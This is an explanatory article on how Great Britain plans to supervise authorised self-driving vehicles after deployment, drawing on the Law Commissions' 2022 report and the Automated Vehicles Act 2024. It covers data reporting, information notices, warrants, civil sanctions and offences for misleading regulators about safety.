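# Monitoring self-driving vehicles and investigating their failures: the Law Commissions' proposals for Great Britain

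## Why does a self-driving vehicle need a regulator after it has been approved?

A self-driving vehicle, which British lawyers call an automated vehicle, can drive itself for at least part of a journey without anyone controlling it or watching the road. In January 2022 two public bodies that advise on law reform, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, recommended a legal framework for these vehicles in Great Britain. They wanted a regulator to keep supervising once the vehicles were in use, and a separate unit to investigate serious collisions without assigning blame. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to carry out the recommendations, but the parts on supervision and investigation are not yet in force.

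### The review

The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit, asked the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission to review the rules that would let automated vehicles onto the roads safely. The Commissions explain in their joint report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), that whether the vehicles should be there at all was outside their brief. They had never before been asked to reform the law ahead of a technology, and they acknowledged that there was much they could not foresee. Setting rules too early might stifle development, but waiting too long might lead to avoidable deaths. They therefore gave regulators and future ministers more discretion than they would have in a settled industry, and deliberately left some gaps in their proposals.

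The Law Commissions consulted three times. The first paper, in November 2018, covered safety and liability and drew 178 written responses. The second, in October 2019, covered passenger services with no responsible person on board and drew 109. Many respondents found its distinction between passenger services and other driverless vehicles too complicated, so the Commissions dropped it. The third, in December 2020, set out a whole regulatory framework and drew 117. The Commissions also held more than 350 meetings. Their joint report, published on 26 January 2022, made 75 recommendations.

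Nicholas Paines QC, then Public Law Commissioner and one of five Commissioners for England and Wales, spoke publicly for the review there, and David Bartos spoke for the Scottish Commission. In a short statement in the Law Commission's launch press release, *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, Paines described an "unprecedented opportunity to promote public acceptance" through the recommendations on safety assurance. He added that the reforms would clarify legal liability and could make accessibility a priority from the outset. The detailed reasoning is the joint work of both Commissions, not Paines's personal view.

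### From driver to company

Road law in Britain, and internationally, has one set of rules for how manufacturers design vehicles and another for how people drive them. An automated driving system (ADS) falls under both, because it is equipment in the car and also determines how the car behaves in traffic. An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, which includes noticing and responding to what is on the road as well as steering, accelerating and braking. Advanced cruise control cannot do all of that, so the person using it is still the driver and is still responsible for everything the car does.

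Consultees wanted a clear distinction between systems that need a person's attention and those that do not. They cited research on what they called the problem of passivity, which is that people are worse at watching a task than at doing it and respond poorly to events once their minds have wandered. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought it would be wrong to hold someone accountable for missing a hazard after telling them they did not need to look.

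While the ADS is driving, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" rather than a driver. Section 46 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a user-in-charge as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, including for speeding, running red lights and dangerous driving. They must still arrange insurance, secure any load and see that children wear seat belts. They must also be qualified and fit to drive, and cannot sleep, because the ADS may issue a "transition demand", a clear signal to take over that gives them enough time to do so.

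If a car broke the speed limit today, the police would pursue the driver. Under the proposed scheme, if a car speeds while driving itself on a motorway, the person behind the wheel has committed no offence, and no one else is at the controls to prosecute.

The Commissions proposed that each self-driving vehicle have an Authorised Self-Driving Entity (ASDE), the manufacturer or developer that puts the vehicle forward for approval and is responsible for how it drives itself. The ASDE may be a carmaker, a software firm or a partnership between them. It must show that it was closely involved in assessing the vehicle's safety, and it must have enough money to respond to regulatory action and organise a recall. An earlier version of the name referred only to the driving system, but the Commissions changed it after consultees objected that the system's safety cannot be separated from that of the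 rest of the vehicle.

If the vehicle drives in a way that would be a crime for a human driver, the matter goes to the regulator and the ASDE, which are supposed to establish what happened and stop it happening again. The Commissions described this as a move away from criminal enforcement of traffic rules towards a no-blame safety culture, although a company can still face sanctions.

Some vehicles will have no user-in-charge, so anyone inside is only a passenger. The Commissions proposed that a licensed organisation, the "no user-in-charge" (NUIC) operator, should oversee each journey these vehicles make, usually from a remote control room. Its staff would respond when a vehicle reported a problem it could not handle or was in a collision. They would not watch the road all the time, because a vehicle that needed constant watching would count as remotely controlled, not self-driving. The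 ASDE would still be responsible for the driving, although one firm could hold both roles.

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 had already largely provided for compensating victims. Under the Act, the insurer pays people injured by a self-driving vehicle, and they need not prove that anyone was at fault. But nothing had replaced the pressure that criminal law puts on drivers to drive well.

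### Approval and authorisation

Under the proposals, a vehicle would have to pass two checks before it could drive itself on a public road. The first is approval, the technical process that every vehicle already goes through. Officials test systems, components and then the whole vehicle against specifications. A manufacturer could get its automated driving system (ADS) approved under international rules or a new domestic scheme. An approved vehicle may go on sale, but its owner may not yet treat it as self-driving.

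The second check, authorisation, is new. The authority must be satisfied that a feature can drive safely and legally even if nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. It also records the conditions in which the feature may operate (for example, only on motorways or not in snow) and whether there must be a user-in-charge. It assesses whether the company applying to be the ASDE has the skill and money to keep the vehicle safe and up to date. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) distinguish the two checks by their legal effect: approval allows a vehicle to be registered, while authorisation determines whether responsibility moves away from the human.

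This is a demanding pair of tests, and it is fair to ask why they are not enough.

### Why one check before sale is not enough

A self-driving vehicle needs a regulator after approval partly because the rules of the road keep changing. The Highway Code changed 14 times between 2016 and 2019, and another large revision, to give priority to vulnerable road users, was due three days after the joint report came out. Councils also alter junctions, bus lanes and cycle lanes. A human driver can read a new sign or hear about a new rule, but the developer of an ADS may have to change its software. The insurer AXA told the Commissions that a vehicle might comply on the day of its approval and then "quickly become out of step with regulation". Every vehicle running the same software could then make the same mistake.

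The digital maps that self-driving vehicles use can also become out of date after a vehicle is approved. The 2024 Act includes a measure, which the Commissions had not recommended, that can require traffic authorities to supply their speed limits, closures and bus lane hours in a common digital format. The Department for Transport expects this data to be used in digital maps for self-driving vehicles.

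The vehicle also changes after approval. Developers update its software throughout its life, so a car in its third year on the road may not behave like the one that passed the tests. Approval bodies have begun to allow for this. Two United Nations regulations, on software updates and on cybersecurity, require manufacturers to maintain proper systems for managing both as a condition of approval. An authority can use these rules to judge how a company intends to make changes, but not to predict how a particular update will perform in traffic. This is partly why the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought the line between approval and later supervision was becoming blurred.

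Another reason is that testing misses some faults. Many kinds of road user share public roads, in what the Commissions called an "almost infinite number of scenarios", and clear rules do not cover all of them. Some consultees wanted regulators to be ready in case an authority approved a vehicle and later discovered that it was unsafe. One of them, CertiCAV, argued that experience on the road should also inform the standards for later approvals. This seems the hardest of the reasons to answer, because testers cannot foresee every situation, whereas better testing and prompt updates might reduce the other problems.

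Ordinary cars also develop faults, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) already monitors vehicles on the British market and deals with recalls. The Commissions took account of the DVSA's powers and proposed to add to them. The recall system was designed for defective products, not for a car that blocks a bus lane or misjudges a junction while all its components are working. Until now, the police have dealt with the driver in such cases.

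Of the 63 respondents to the third consultation who answered the question, 56 (89%) supported a statutory scheme to assure safety after deployment, seven made other comments and nobody disagreed. In Recommendation 18, the Law Commissions then proposed that a new Act should set up an "in-use" safety scheme, with a regulator responsible for monitoring authorised vehicles and investigating their traffic infractions, and with powers to enforce its decisions. A traffic infraction is driving by the ADS that would bring a human driver a prosecution or a civil penalty. The responses are good evidence that informed opinion saw the need for a scheme, but weaker evidence for any particular design, because the people who reply to a technical consultation select themselves and the question was one of principle.

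When asked whether the body that authorises vehicles should also supervise them, 29 of 63 respondents wanted separate bodies, 15 wanted one and 19 gave other answers. The National Engineering Policy Centre worried that the pressures of type approval would compromise safety if one body did both jobs. The Bar Council argued, in effect, that Britain had too few specialists to split between two agencies and that neither would catch some problems. The Commissions made no recommendation. They expected the Vehicle Certification Agency to handle authorisation at first and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) to handle supervision. Both sets of powers would legally belong to the Secretary of State for Transport, who could reassign them, so the "in-use regulator" is a role rather than a new organisation.

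### The Act so far

The government responded to the recommendations in August 2022, and the Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024. Only Part 7, on general matters, took effect that day. Under section 99, ministers bring the rest into force by regulations. The previous Conservative government had expected driverless cars in 2026, but by May 2025 the expected date had moved to 2027, as Moran reported in *Driverless cars arrival on UK roads delayed until 2027* (2025). On 10 June 2025 the Department for Transport gave the second half of 2027 as the date for the full Act, the most precise official date since then.

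A few provisions of the Automated Vehicles Act came into force before the rest. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* reports that existing offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts have extended to software since 1 January 2026. Most of Part 5, which creates permits for automated passenger services, followed on 15 May 2026, together with the power to demand digital traffic data. Digital Policy Alert notes that the section on civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules was left out. These changes did not bring in authorisation, the user-in-charge's immunity, the in-use scheme or the collision investigators.

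Ministers are still deciding how those parts will work in practice. In December 2025 the Department for Transport opened a call for evidence, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* (2025), with questions on in-use regulation, monetary penalties and incident investigation, among other subjects. It closed on 5 March 2026. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reported that summer, in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, that the government had not published a formal response.

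The timetable depends on a second consultation. Under the Act, the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until a "statement of safety principles" is in effect. This statement is the Act's version of the published safety standard that the Commissions recommended, and it must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. On 17 June 2026 the minister Simon Lightwood opened a consultation on a draft, to run until September. He said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final text would go before Parliament in 2027. Until the statement is in effect, there will be no ASDE to hold to account and no authorised vehicles for an in-use regulator to supervise.

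Passengers in London can nevertheless hail a car that steers itself. Uber and the British developer Wayve began a paid service on 3 September 2026, with fewer than 20 cars, according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). Popa explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) that the companies did not use the new permits. Transport for London licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which must have a licensed driver at the wheel. That driver is legally responsible throughout the trip, even while the software is driving, so the police can still prosecute the driver if the car runs a red light.

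Operators in London would need a government permit and Transport for London's consent to remove the driver. In September, none had completed even the first stage of the application. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) recorded that several companies still hoped to launch passenger services before the end of the year, and that Transport for London had promised guidance on how it would decide but had given no date.

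## How would the regulator find out that something has gone wrong?

The in-use regulator would depend on information from others, mainly the companies, the police and local councils, to monitor self-driving vehicles and investigate their traffic infractions.

### Measuring the whole fleet

Recommendation 19 would legally require the regulator to measure automated driving against the government's published safety standard and publish the results. Recommendation 20 would let the regulator demand data from ASDEs and NUIC operators to compare their vehicles with conventional ones. The Commissions saw this as central to the regulator's work, because it would check the companies' safety claims and could reassure the public. The regulator would have to consider every risk that comes with automation, including crashes just after a person takes back control and crashes in which someone wrongly believes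 the car is driving itself.

Researchers distinguish between lagging and leading measures of safety. A lagging measure counts harm that has already happened, such as deaths and injuries. A leading measure tracks signs of danger before anyone is hurt, such as how often a vehicle runs a red light. The Commissions wanted the regulator to explore both kinds and commission research on them.

Comparing the safety of self-driving vehicles and human drivers is difficult. Official statistics are reliable on deaths, but deaths are so rare that a small fleet could go for years without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers. Minor collisions are common enough to compare, but the statistics on them are much less reliable. A self-driving car that logs every minor collision could look worse than human drivers simply because many of theirs go unrecorded.

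Better figures on human driving would require monitoring more human drivers. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, told the Commissions that drivers should know about any monitoring and consent to it, for example when they take out an insurance policy that tracks their driving. It also wanted limits on using the data against the drivers who supplied it. The Commissions replied that these concerns were about how to make the comparison, not whether to make it. That is true, but drivers who agree to be tracked may well be more careful than those who refuse, which would skew the results.

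Section 38 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* turns Recommendation 19 into a duty on the Secretary of State for Transport, who must monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles, assess whether it is consistent with the statement of safety principles, and publish a report every year. It omits the Commissions' proposed duty to explore different measures. The first reporting period is the 12 months beginning with the month in which the first authorisation takes effect. If that happens in the second half of 2027, the first report cannot appear before the summer of 2028.

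### What counts as safe enough

The Commissions consulted on three safety standards. A self-driving vehicle might have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Respondents all wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about the rest, so the Commissions left the choice to the Secretary of State. Parliament then set careful and competent driving as the minimum.

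The Department for Transport's draft statement of June 2026 keeps to that minimum. The department argued that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. It thought a higher standard would go beyond the emerging international rules and delay the vehicles' arrival. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had considered the standard unambitious given what the vehicles can do.

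The draft has ten principles, which mostly describe behaviour. For example, a self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, respond safely to the emergency services and operate only within the limits of its design. The department suggested that the in-use regulator might use the principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction. They seem well suited to that, since an official can ask whether a car that hit a cyclist responded to the hazard in time. The principles do not cover the handover from the ADS to a person, which the department plans to deal with elsewhere in the framework.

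The department decided against a numerical target, such as requiring self-driving vehicles to have a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expected Britain to have too few self-driving vehicles in the short to medium term to give statistically significant results. Some police forces have also had problems recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable. And because collision figures are available only after vehicles are in use, officials would not have them when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. This last reason does not apply to the annual report, which covers vehicles already on the road. In June 2026 the department was still working out which measures that report would use.

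Most of the evidence the department cited comes from the United States. Research by Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The department acknowledged that these results come from one operator and might not hold for other companies or in Britain.

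The London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that the American results would carry over to London's complicated roads. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the operators' claims in evidence to the committee. The London Assembly's *how safe are robocabs* (2026) notes two further objections from sceptics, that like-for-like comparisons with human drivers are misleading and that the vehicles have not driven enough miles. The mileage objection is stronger for deaths than for injuries, which are common enough to show a difference as large as the one Waymo reported. A bigger problem for a British regulator is that the figures mostly compare Waymo with drivers in general, while the legal standard is the careful and competent driver. Under the tenth draft principle, the comparison would be with British drivers who are unimpaired,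 undistracted and law-abiding, but ordinary collision statistics do not separate them from other drivers.

### A car at 37 miles an hour

The Commissions used speeding to show how the regulator would handle a single breach. A camera records a car doing 37 mph in a 30 mph zone. The police send the registered keeper a notice of intended prosecution, as they do now. The keeper replies with data from the car showing that the ADS was driving. If the software seems to be at fault, the police refer the case to the in-use regulator, which asks the ASDE how and why the breach happened.

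The keeper can only do this if the car has kept the right records. The Commissions recommended that the authority authorise a vehicle only if it can record its location when the ADS switches on or off and when it detects a collision. International rules for automated lane keeping, a motorway feature, require the car to record the time but, because of privacy concerns, not the location. The Commissions thought the time alone was not enough, because a car might not register a minor collision and witnesses are unlikely to know the time precisely enough to match it to the car's log.

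No penalty would be automatic. A human driver might receive a £130 fine, but a fine of that size would matter little to a car manufacturer and would not correct the software. The regulator would first establish the cause, perhaps a missed sign or an out-of-date map, and then choose a sanction. The ASDE could challenge both the finding and the sanction.

Of 71 respondents, 53 agreed that the regulator should investigate all traffic infractions, including those that put nobody in danger, and only three disagreed. The bus company FirstGroup pointed out that a self-driving car straying into a bus lane could delay up to 100 people. The Commissions also considered infractions an important leading measure, meaning one that can reveal a risk before it causes harm. A car that misses a speed limit sign on an empty road may hurt nobody, but the same error could be fatal outside a school.

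The Institute of Highway Engineers warned that investigating every infraction would be an "impossibly large task" unless the regulator relied on reports from other agencies. The Commissions agreed. Under Recommendation 21 the regulator would only have to investigate infractions referred to it, and it would not become involved until someone had established that the ADS was driving. Under Recommendation 22 it would also agree a protocol with the police and councils to avoid duplicating their work.

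This makes the workload manageable, but the regulator would mostly learn about what cameras, police officers and council staff happened to catch. If a car ran a red light at a junction with no camera, the regulator might never know. The Commissions hoped the regulator would also accept reports from insurers and the public, though they did not expect many from the public at first. A cyclist cut off by a car may not know whether it was driving itself, and would have to ask the police.

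Section 39 of the Act goes further on detection by requiring ministers to make arrangements to identify incidents that might justify enforcement action, enquire into their causes and decide how to respond. Under section 40, they can require police forces, councils and Transport for London to report incidents, but only those that these bodies have learned about through their own work. The section 39 arrangements, however, need only be ones that ministers consider "effective and proportionate". In its December 2025 call for evidence, the Department for Transport said that not every infraction would warrant an investigation and that it would consider the harm done and the future risk. If it does not investigate minor cases, it will still need to count them to get the early warnings that the Commissions wanted.

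### Reports from the companies

The government expects companies to report far more about themselves than the Commissions expected. The Commissions recommended that ASDEs be required to report incidents as a condition of authorisation, but doubted that self-reporting would uncover many traffic infractions at first. A vehicle generally follows its programming and may be unable to detect errors in it. The Commissions suspected that most infractions would come from missed signs or from maps that did not yet show a new speed limit, and a company unaware of the new limit could not report that its vehicles were breaking it.

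The Department for Transport expects that companies will give details of traffic infractions in regular reports. Its examples include stopping on a pedestrian crossing and carrying passengers under 14 without seat belts. The seat belt example goes beyond the Commissions' definition of an infraction, which covered only the driving itself. Operators of vehicles with no user-in-charge (NUIC) would also notify the regulator of incidents, while users-in-charge would report them to the police under existing law.

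The call for evidence asks how a company might work out that its vehicle has committed an infraction. The Commissions raised the same problem, and the department has not yet given its own answer. The digital traffic data that ministers can now require from councils may help, because a company could check its vehicles' logs against current speed limits and bus lane hours. The data would not help with misjudged overtaking, or where a council's data was wrong.

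International rules may add another set of reports. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops vehicle regulations that many countries share, has drafted a regulation on automated driving systems. The Department for Transport said in December 2025 that the draft would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and send three types of report about specified events: initial notifications, short-term reports and periodic reports. The contents and deadlines were still under negotiation. In June 2026 the department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027, if adopted.

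Reports from companies would help the regulator notice faults that no police officer had seen. But the companies would have a commercial interest in appearing safe, so the regulator would need to check their reports against police, council and insurance records. Misleading the regulator about safety would be a crime.

### Demanding information

The Act gives ministers several ways to obtain information that a company has not volunteered. Section 14 lets them make regular data collection and sharing a requirement of authorisation or of a NUIC operator's licence, but they must specify the purpose of any sharing. Section 15 lets them require each company to nominate a person responsible for the information it provides.

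For a particular investigation, ministers can issue an information notice under section 17, specifying what the company must provide, by when and in what form. They can also require the company to convert its data into a different format. Under section 18, they can issue an interview notice requiring the company to produce someone to answer questions. That person must be doing, or have done, paid work for the company but needs no other connection with the United Kingdom, and can attend by video. The interviewee can therefore be an engineer in California or Shenzhen who understands the driving system. Ministers can use both kinds of notice to find out whether, how or why a vehicle committed an infraction, to check whether it still meets the test for self-driving, or to help a foreign regulator that asks for information.

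Ignoring a notice is an offence under section 20, as is giving false or misleading information in response. Section 22 generally stops prosecutors from using a person's answers against them in a criminal trial, so an engineer has less reason to stay silent about a mistake. There are exceptions for offences such as lying to the regulator.

The Commissions also recommended search warrants, to fill a gap that their own scheme would create. The police can obtain a warrant when they reasonably believe that someone has committed an offence. Once it is clear that the ADS was driving, nobody has committed a driving offence, so that power no longer applies. Recommendation 29 would let the regulator apply for a warrant. The Commissions intended these warrants for companies that refused to provide information or were likely to destroy it, and hoped that the regulator would seldom need them. Such powers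 are common in Britain. In 2020 the Law Commission counted 176 search warrant provisions in 138 pieces of legislation.

Sections 28 and 29 of the Act broadly follow this recommendation. A justice of the peace, or a sheriff in Scotland, can grant a warrant if the company has ignored a notice or seems likely to, if a notice requiring someone to attend has failed to produce the information, or if the matter is too urgent to wait. Officials may then search the premises and operate computers there, but may take something away only if copying it would not be enough. The Department for Transport has asked about cases where the relevant data is encrypted or stored on another company's servers. Searching an office in Britain may not produce the data if it is held overseas and nobody in the office can access it.

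### One regulator or two

Most consultees who took a side wanted separate bodies for authorisation and supervision. Retained European law required the authorities that approve vehicles and those that monitor the market to work independently, although Britain was now free to change this. The law firm Pinsent Masons argued for keeping the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) and the DVSA separate, so that each could have priorities and powers suited to its task. The Commissions noted that the two already exchange information about ordinary vehicles. The VCA tells the DVSA about problems with approved models, and the DVSA arranges a recall or other remedy with the manufacturer. The DVSA also reports faults it finds on the road to the VCA, which considers whether to amend or withdraw the approval.

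In December 2025 the Department for Transport said that the in-use regulator would probably not be a single body, and that the DVSA and VCA were likely to share many of its main responsibilities. The VCA will also approve and authorise vehicles, so it would help to supervise vehicles it had passed as safe. This is close to the conflict of interest that supporters of separate bodies wanted to avoid.

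Splitting the work between two agencies could also lead both to miss some problems, as supporters of a single body feared. UNECE reports would go to the authority that approved the vehicle, which in Britain is the VCA. The Commissions pointed out that under the existing lane-keeping rules this authority might be in another country. If the DVSA receives the police referrals, neither agency will see the whole pattern unless they combine their records. The department says it is working to streamline reporting between the bodies.

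### What local authorities can find out

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), an analysis of the consultation responses, lists a prominent role for local transport authorities among the main themes. When the Commissions asked how the regulator could stay open to outside views, 26 of 55 respondents favoured an advisory committee and 14 a duty to consult. Recommendation 30 proposed a duty to engage with local traffic authorities, the emergency services, road user groups and experts, but left the method to the regulator. Sections 38 to 40 of the Act, on monitoring and incidents, contain no such duty, though section 2 requires ministers to consult businesses, road users and safety groups when they prepare the statement of safety principles.

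London shows why local authorities want more than consultation. In October 2026 the London Assembly Transport Committee reported evidence of vehicles hesitating, making unexpected manoeuvres and interacting poorly with the emergency services. It said Transport for London's forthcoming guidance must require operators to present clear plans for sharing data. Wright (2026) reports in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that the committee also wanted compulsory monitoring of "empty miles", the distance robotaxis drive without passengers.

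Transport for London may struggle to enforce any of this. Once it has consented to a passenger permit, the government monitors the service and takes any enforcement action. Wright reports that Transport for London's strategy director told the committee it would have "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". So its best opportunity to secure incident data is before it consents. The committee wants the government to give Transport for London the licensing power as well.

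Once the full Act is in force, section 40 will let ministers require Transport for London to report incidents involving authorised vehicles, but it gives Transport for London no right to receive reports. Under section 42, officials commit an offence if they pass on information that a company has supplied under the authorisation scheme, unless regulations or another law allow it. They have a defence if the company consented.

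## What could the regulator do to the company responsible?

In Recommendation 24, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission proposed seven non-criminal sanctions that the in-use regulator could choose from when an ASDE's vehicle breaks the rules of the road. They reserved prosecution for companies and managers who mislead regulators about safety.

### Why sanctions came before prosecution

Criminal cases can be slow and expensive, and their outcome is uncertain. The Commissions thought a regulator with its own sanctions could act sooner and match its response to the seriousness of the breach. Other British regulators already had such powers. The Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 provides for fixed penalties, stop notices and undertakings in which a business agrees to fix a problem.

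The Commissions also drew on Richard Macrory's 2006 report on regulatory sanctions. Macrory argued that regulators should normally start with advice and incentives, but that companies are more likely to comply if they know sanctions could follow. Of the 68 consultees who answered the question of whether the regulator should have all seven sanctions, 58 (85%) agreed and only one disagreed.

Under the General Product Safety Regulations 2005, the DVSA can already issue a recall notice for a dangerous car, which obliges the manufacturer to make reasonable efforts to get it back from customers. It can do this only if no lesser measure would remove the risk and the manufacturer's own efforts are inadequate, and it must give at least seven days' notice. It can also halt sales or require warnings. In practice, it expects the manufacturer to agree a plan, which might involve only a change to the servicing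 schedule.

Recalls are ill-suited to cases where a car drives badly but has no defect, and they would give the regulator too few options against a company that would not cooperate. The Commissions therefore wanted the regulator to have more flexible sanctions as well.

### From a warning to withdrawal

The mildest sanction is a warning, which could be informal advice or a formal caution. Several consultees wanted the regulator to begin cooperatively, because the company might not be at fault. The owner might have failed to install an update, or the company might not have received details of a new traffic order.

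A civil penalty is a sum that the regulator, not a court, orders the company to pay. The regulator would decide the amount. The industry's trade body, the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), asked for the regulator to publish its approach to setting penalties so that they would be consistent. Recommendation 25 would achieve this by applying existing law to the regulator. That law requires regulators to act transparently and proportionately and to take account of a code, under which they publish their enforcement policy. Industry representatives also wanted a legal maximum for penalties. The Commissions agreed, and Recommendation 26 left the Secretary of State to set the figure.

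Redress orders are for people who have lost out. If one company's cars repeatedly misused bus lanes, for example, a redress order could make the company compensate bus passengers for their longer journeys, whereas a civil penalty would only punish the company. Tracing every passenger would be impractical, so the money might go to all the customers of one bus company, or to a suitable charity or trust. The energy regulator, Ofgem, has a similar arrangement. After a power cut in August 2019, three energy firms agreed to pay £10.5 million into its redress fund. People injured by a self-driving car would not need a redress order, because the insurer already has to pay them.

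A compliance order would require the company to deal with a safety concern, eliminate a malfunction or comply with the law. The Commissions originally proposed that the regulator could order a company to update its software, keep its maps current or communicate better with users. Of 65 respondents, 51 agreed and one disagreed, but several companies objected to the regulator choosing the remedy. The developer Five AI gave the example of a car that hesitates to merge into a lane. The regulator might order a software update when the company would rather fit a better sensor, and the update might break something that used to work. Oxbotica, another developer, doubted that the regulator would have the expertise to decide what steps to take. The SMMT wanted companies to be free to choose the technical solution.

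The Commissions accepted that, for now, the company was likely to understand its system much better than the regulator. Under Recommendation 27, an order on a technical matter would specify the result and leave the company to work out how to achieve it. This seems sensible, since an official can check whether cars still hesitate without knowing how to redesign them, but it is harder to check that the repair has not created a rarer and more dangerous fault. The Commissions expected the most serious penalties to fall on companies that did not respond properly to a compliance order.

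The regulator could make more specific orders about communication, including orders that require or ban particular words and symbols. Recommendation 23 would let it require companies to give owners, registered keepers and users-in-charge clear information throughout a vehicle's life. Existing product safety law covers only warnings on the product and conditions on its marketing. These would not help someone who buys the car second-hand or whose car changes after an update. The Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee also wanted users to pass a competency test. The Commissions thought it was too early for compulsory training because there was little experience on which to base a standard test.

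Suspending authorisation would be a last resort, for a serious breach or a company that ignored a compliance order. The in-use regulator could suspend authorisation itself, and quickly, but it could only recommend permanent withdrawal. The authority that had authorised the vehicle would make that decision. Either measure could apply to one feature or to the whole vehicle. One stakeholder asked who would compensate owners for a feature they could no longer use. The Commissions did not want to distract a safety regulator with consumer disputes, so owners would have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

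As a seventh sanction, which does not fit neatly on this scale, the regulator could recommend that a company attend a restorative conference, where the people most affected by an incident discuss how to repair the harm and prevent another. After a death, for example, senior managers might meet the victim's family to explain what happened and what the company was changing. The Commissions cited an Australian case in which insurance managers visited remote Aboriginal communities where their company had mis-sold policies. The company later agreed to compensate policyholders, pay for financial education and hold an internal inquiry. The Commissions considered this a much better result than litigation would probably have produced.

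Recommendation 28 would give the company a right of appeal against the regulator's decisions.

### The duty of candour

The Commissions did not think a company should be prosecuted merely because a human driver would have been prosecuted for the same manoeuvre. They did support prosecution for lying about safety, because regulators would depend on each company's own test results and on its safety case, the document that sets out why its vehicle is safe. A company might suppress a bad result, or install a "defeat device" that makes the system behave differently in tests than on the road.

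Recommendation 65 would make it an offence for an ASDE or a NUIC operator to withhold safety information, or give false or misleading information, when applying for authorisation or a licence or when answering a regulator's request. Of 73 respondents, 49 agreed with the original proposals, one disagreed and 23 gave other answers. The SMMT accepted that offences might be necessary but wanted them kept for extreme behaviour.

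Prosecutors would not have to prove that the company knew the information was wrong. The company would have a defence if it could show that it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, meaning proper care to prevent the offence. The SMMT and the law firm Mills & Reeve wanted prosecutors to have to disprove this defence once the company had raised it. The Commissions replied that prosecutors would need evidence that only the company held.

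Individuals could also be guilty. The person who signed the safety case, or the response to a request, would commit the offence unless they could show that they had personally exercised due diligence. Other senior managers would be guilty only if they had agreed to the deception or deliberately ignored it. The Commissions first proposed a standard definition of company officers, but developers pointed out that it might include a finance director with no knowledge of safety and miss a technical lead who knew a great deal about it. The final version covers anyone with a significant role in running the company or managing its safety assurance. Junior staff who went along with their managers would not be liable, since they might be afraid of losing their jobs.

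The Commissions decided against two wider duties. Some consultees wanted companies to volunteer new safety information whenever they discovered it, but it would be hard to say when a suspicion had become something a company must disclose. Instead, the regulator would request information at regular intervals, and could ask something as general as whether the company had any other safety concerns. Most consultees also supported a duty to present information clearly, so that a company could not hide a bad test result in thousands of pages. The Commissions thought it would be too easy to judge clarity with hindsight, and suggested that the regulator instead reject a badly organised safety case.

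A more serious, aggravated offence would apply if the missing or misleading information concerned a heightened risk of a certain type of incident, and an incident of that type then killed or seriously injured someone. Suppose a company hides two tests, one with a cyclist and one with a pedestrian, that show its sensors working badly at night. If the same problem then causes one of its cars to hit a tree at night, killing the people inside, the company would be guilty of the aggravated offence. The company would not be guilty of this offence if the car killed someone in daylight, even if the authority would never have authorised the car had it seen the tests.

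Mobileye, which develops driving technology, and Five AI objected that the aggravated offence would punish companies for bad luck, since the lie and the risk it created were the same whether or not anyone died. The Commissions acknowledged the point but thought that people instinctively care about consequences, and that existing driving offences reflect this. They also feared that, without the aggravated offence, a death would bring pressure for charges of manslaughter, a less precisely defined offence. The second reason is stronger because it holds even if the instinct is wrong.

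Sections 24 to 27 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* create these offences, which are in some respects stricter than those the Commissions proposed. Anyone, including junior staff, who destroys, alters or suppresses required safety information to keep accurate information from the government is guilty. It is also an offence to omit safety information that a company must provide under an authorisation or licensing requirement. If ministers require regular safety reports, this offence could come close to the continuing duty that the Commissions rejected. The person nominated as responsible for the information can be guilty even if the company has a due diligence defence, so they need to be able to prove that they took precautions themselves.

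The maximum prison sentence is five years for the basic offence and 14 years for the aggravated one. The Commissions made no recommendation on sentences but compared the basic offence with one in medicines law that carries up to two years. Section 25 adds a defence for a company that can prove its earlier offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk when the incident happened. A company that corrected its false test results before a crash might be able to use this defence.

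### What Parliament changed

The Act gives the Secretary of State the power to impose all the sanctions, and the Secretary of State may assign the civil ones to traffic commissioners, the officials who license bus and lorry operators. The sanctions apply to NUIC operators as well as ASDEs. A company does not face civil sanctions for a vehicle's traffic infraction if a separate NUIC operator caused it entirely by breaching its licensing requirements.

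| What the Commissions recommended | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Clear information for users (23) | Changed: no separate sanctioning power, but ministers could make it a condition of authorisation |
| Warnings (24) | Left out of the Act's list of sanctions; the Department for Transport plans to use them informally |
| Civil penalties (24) | Kept, as monetary penalty notices |
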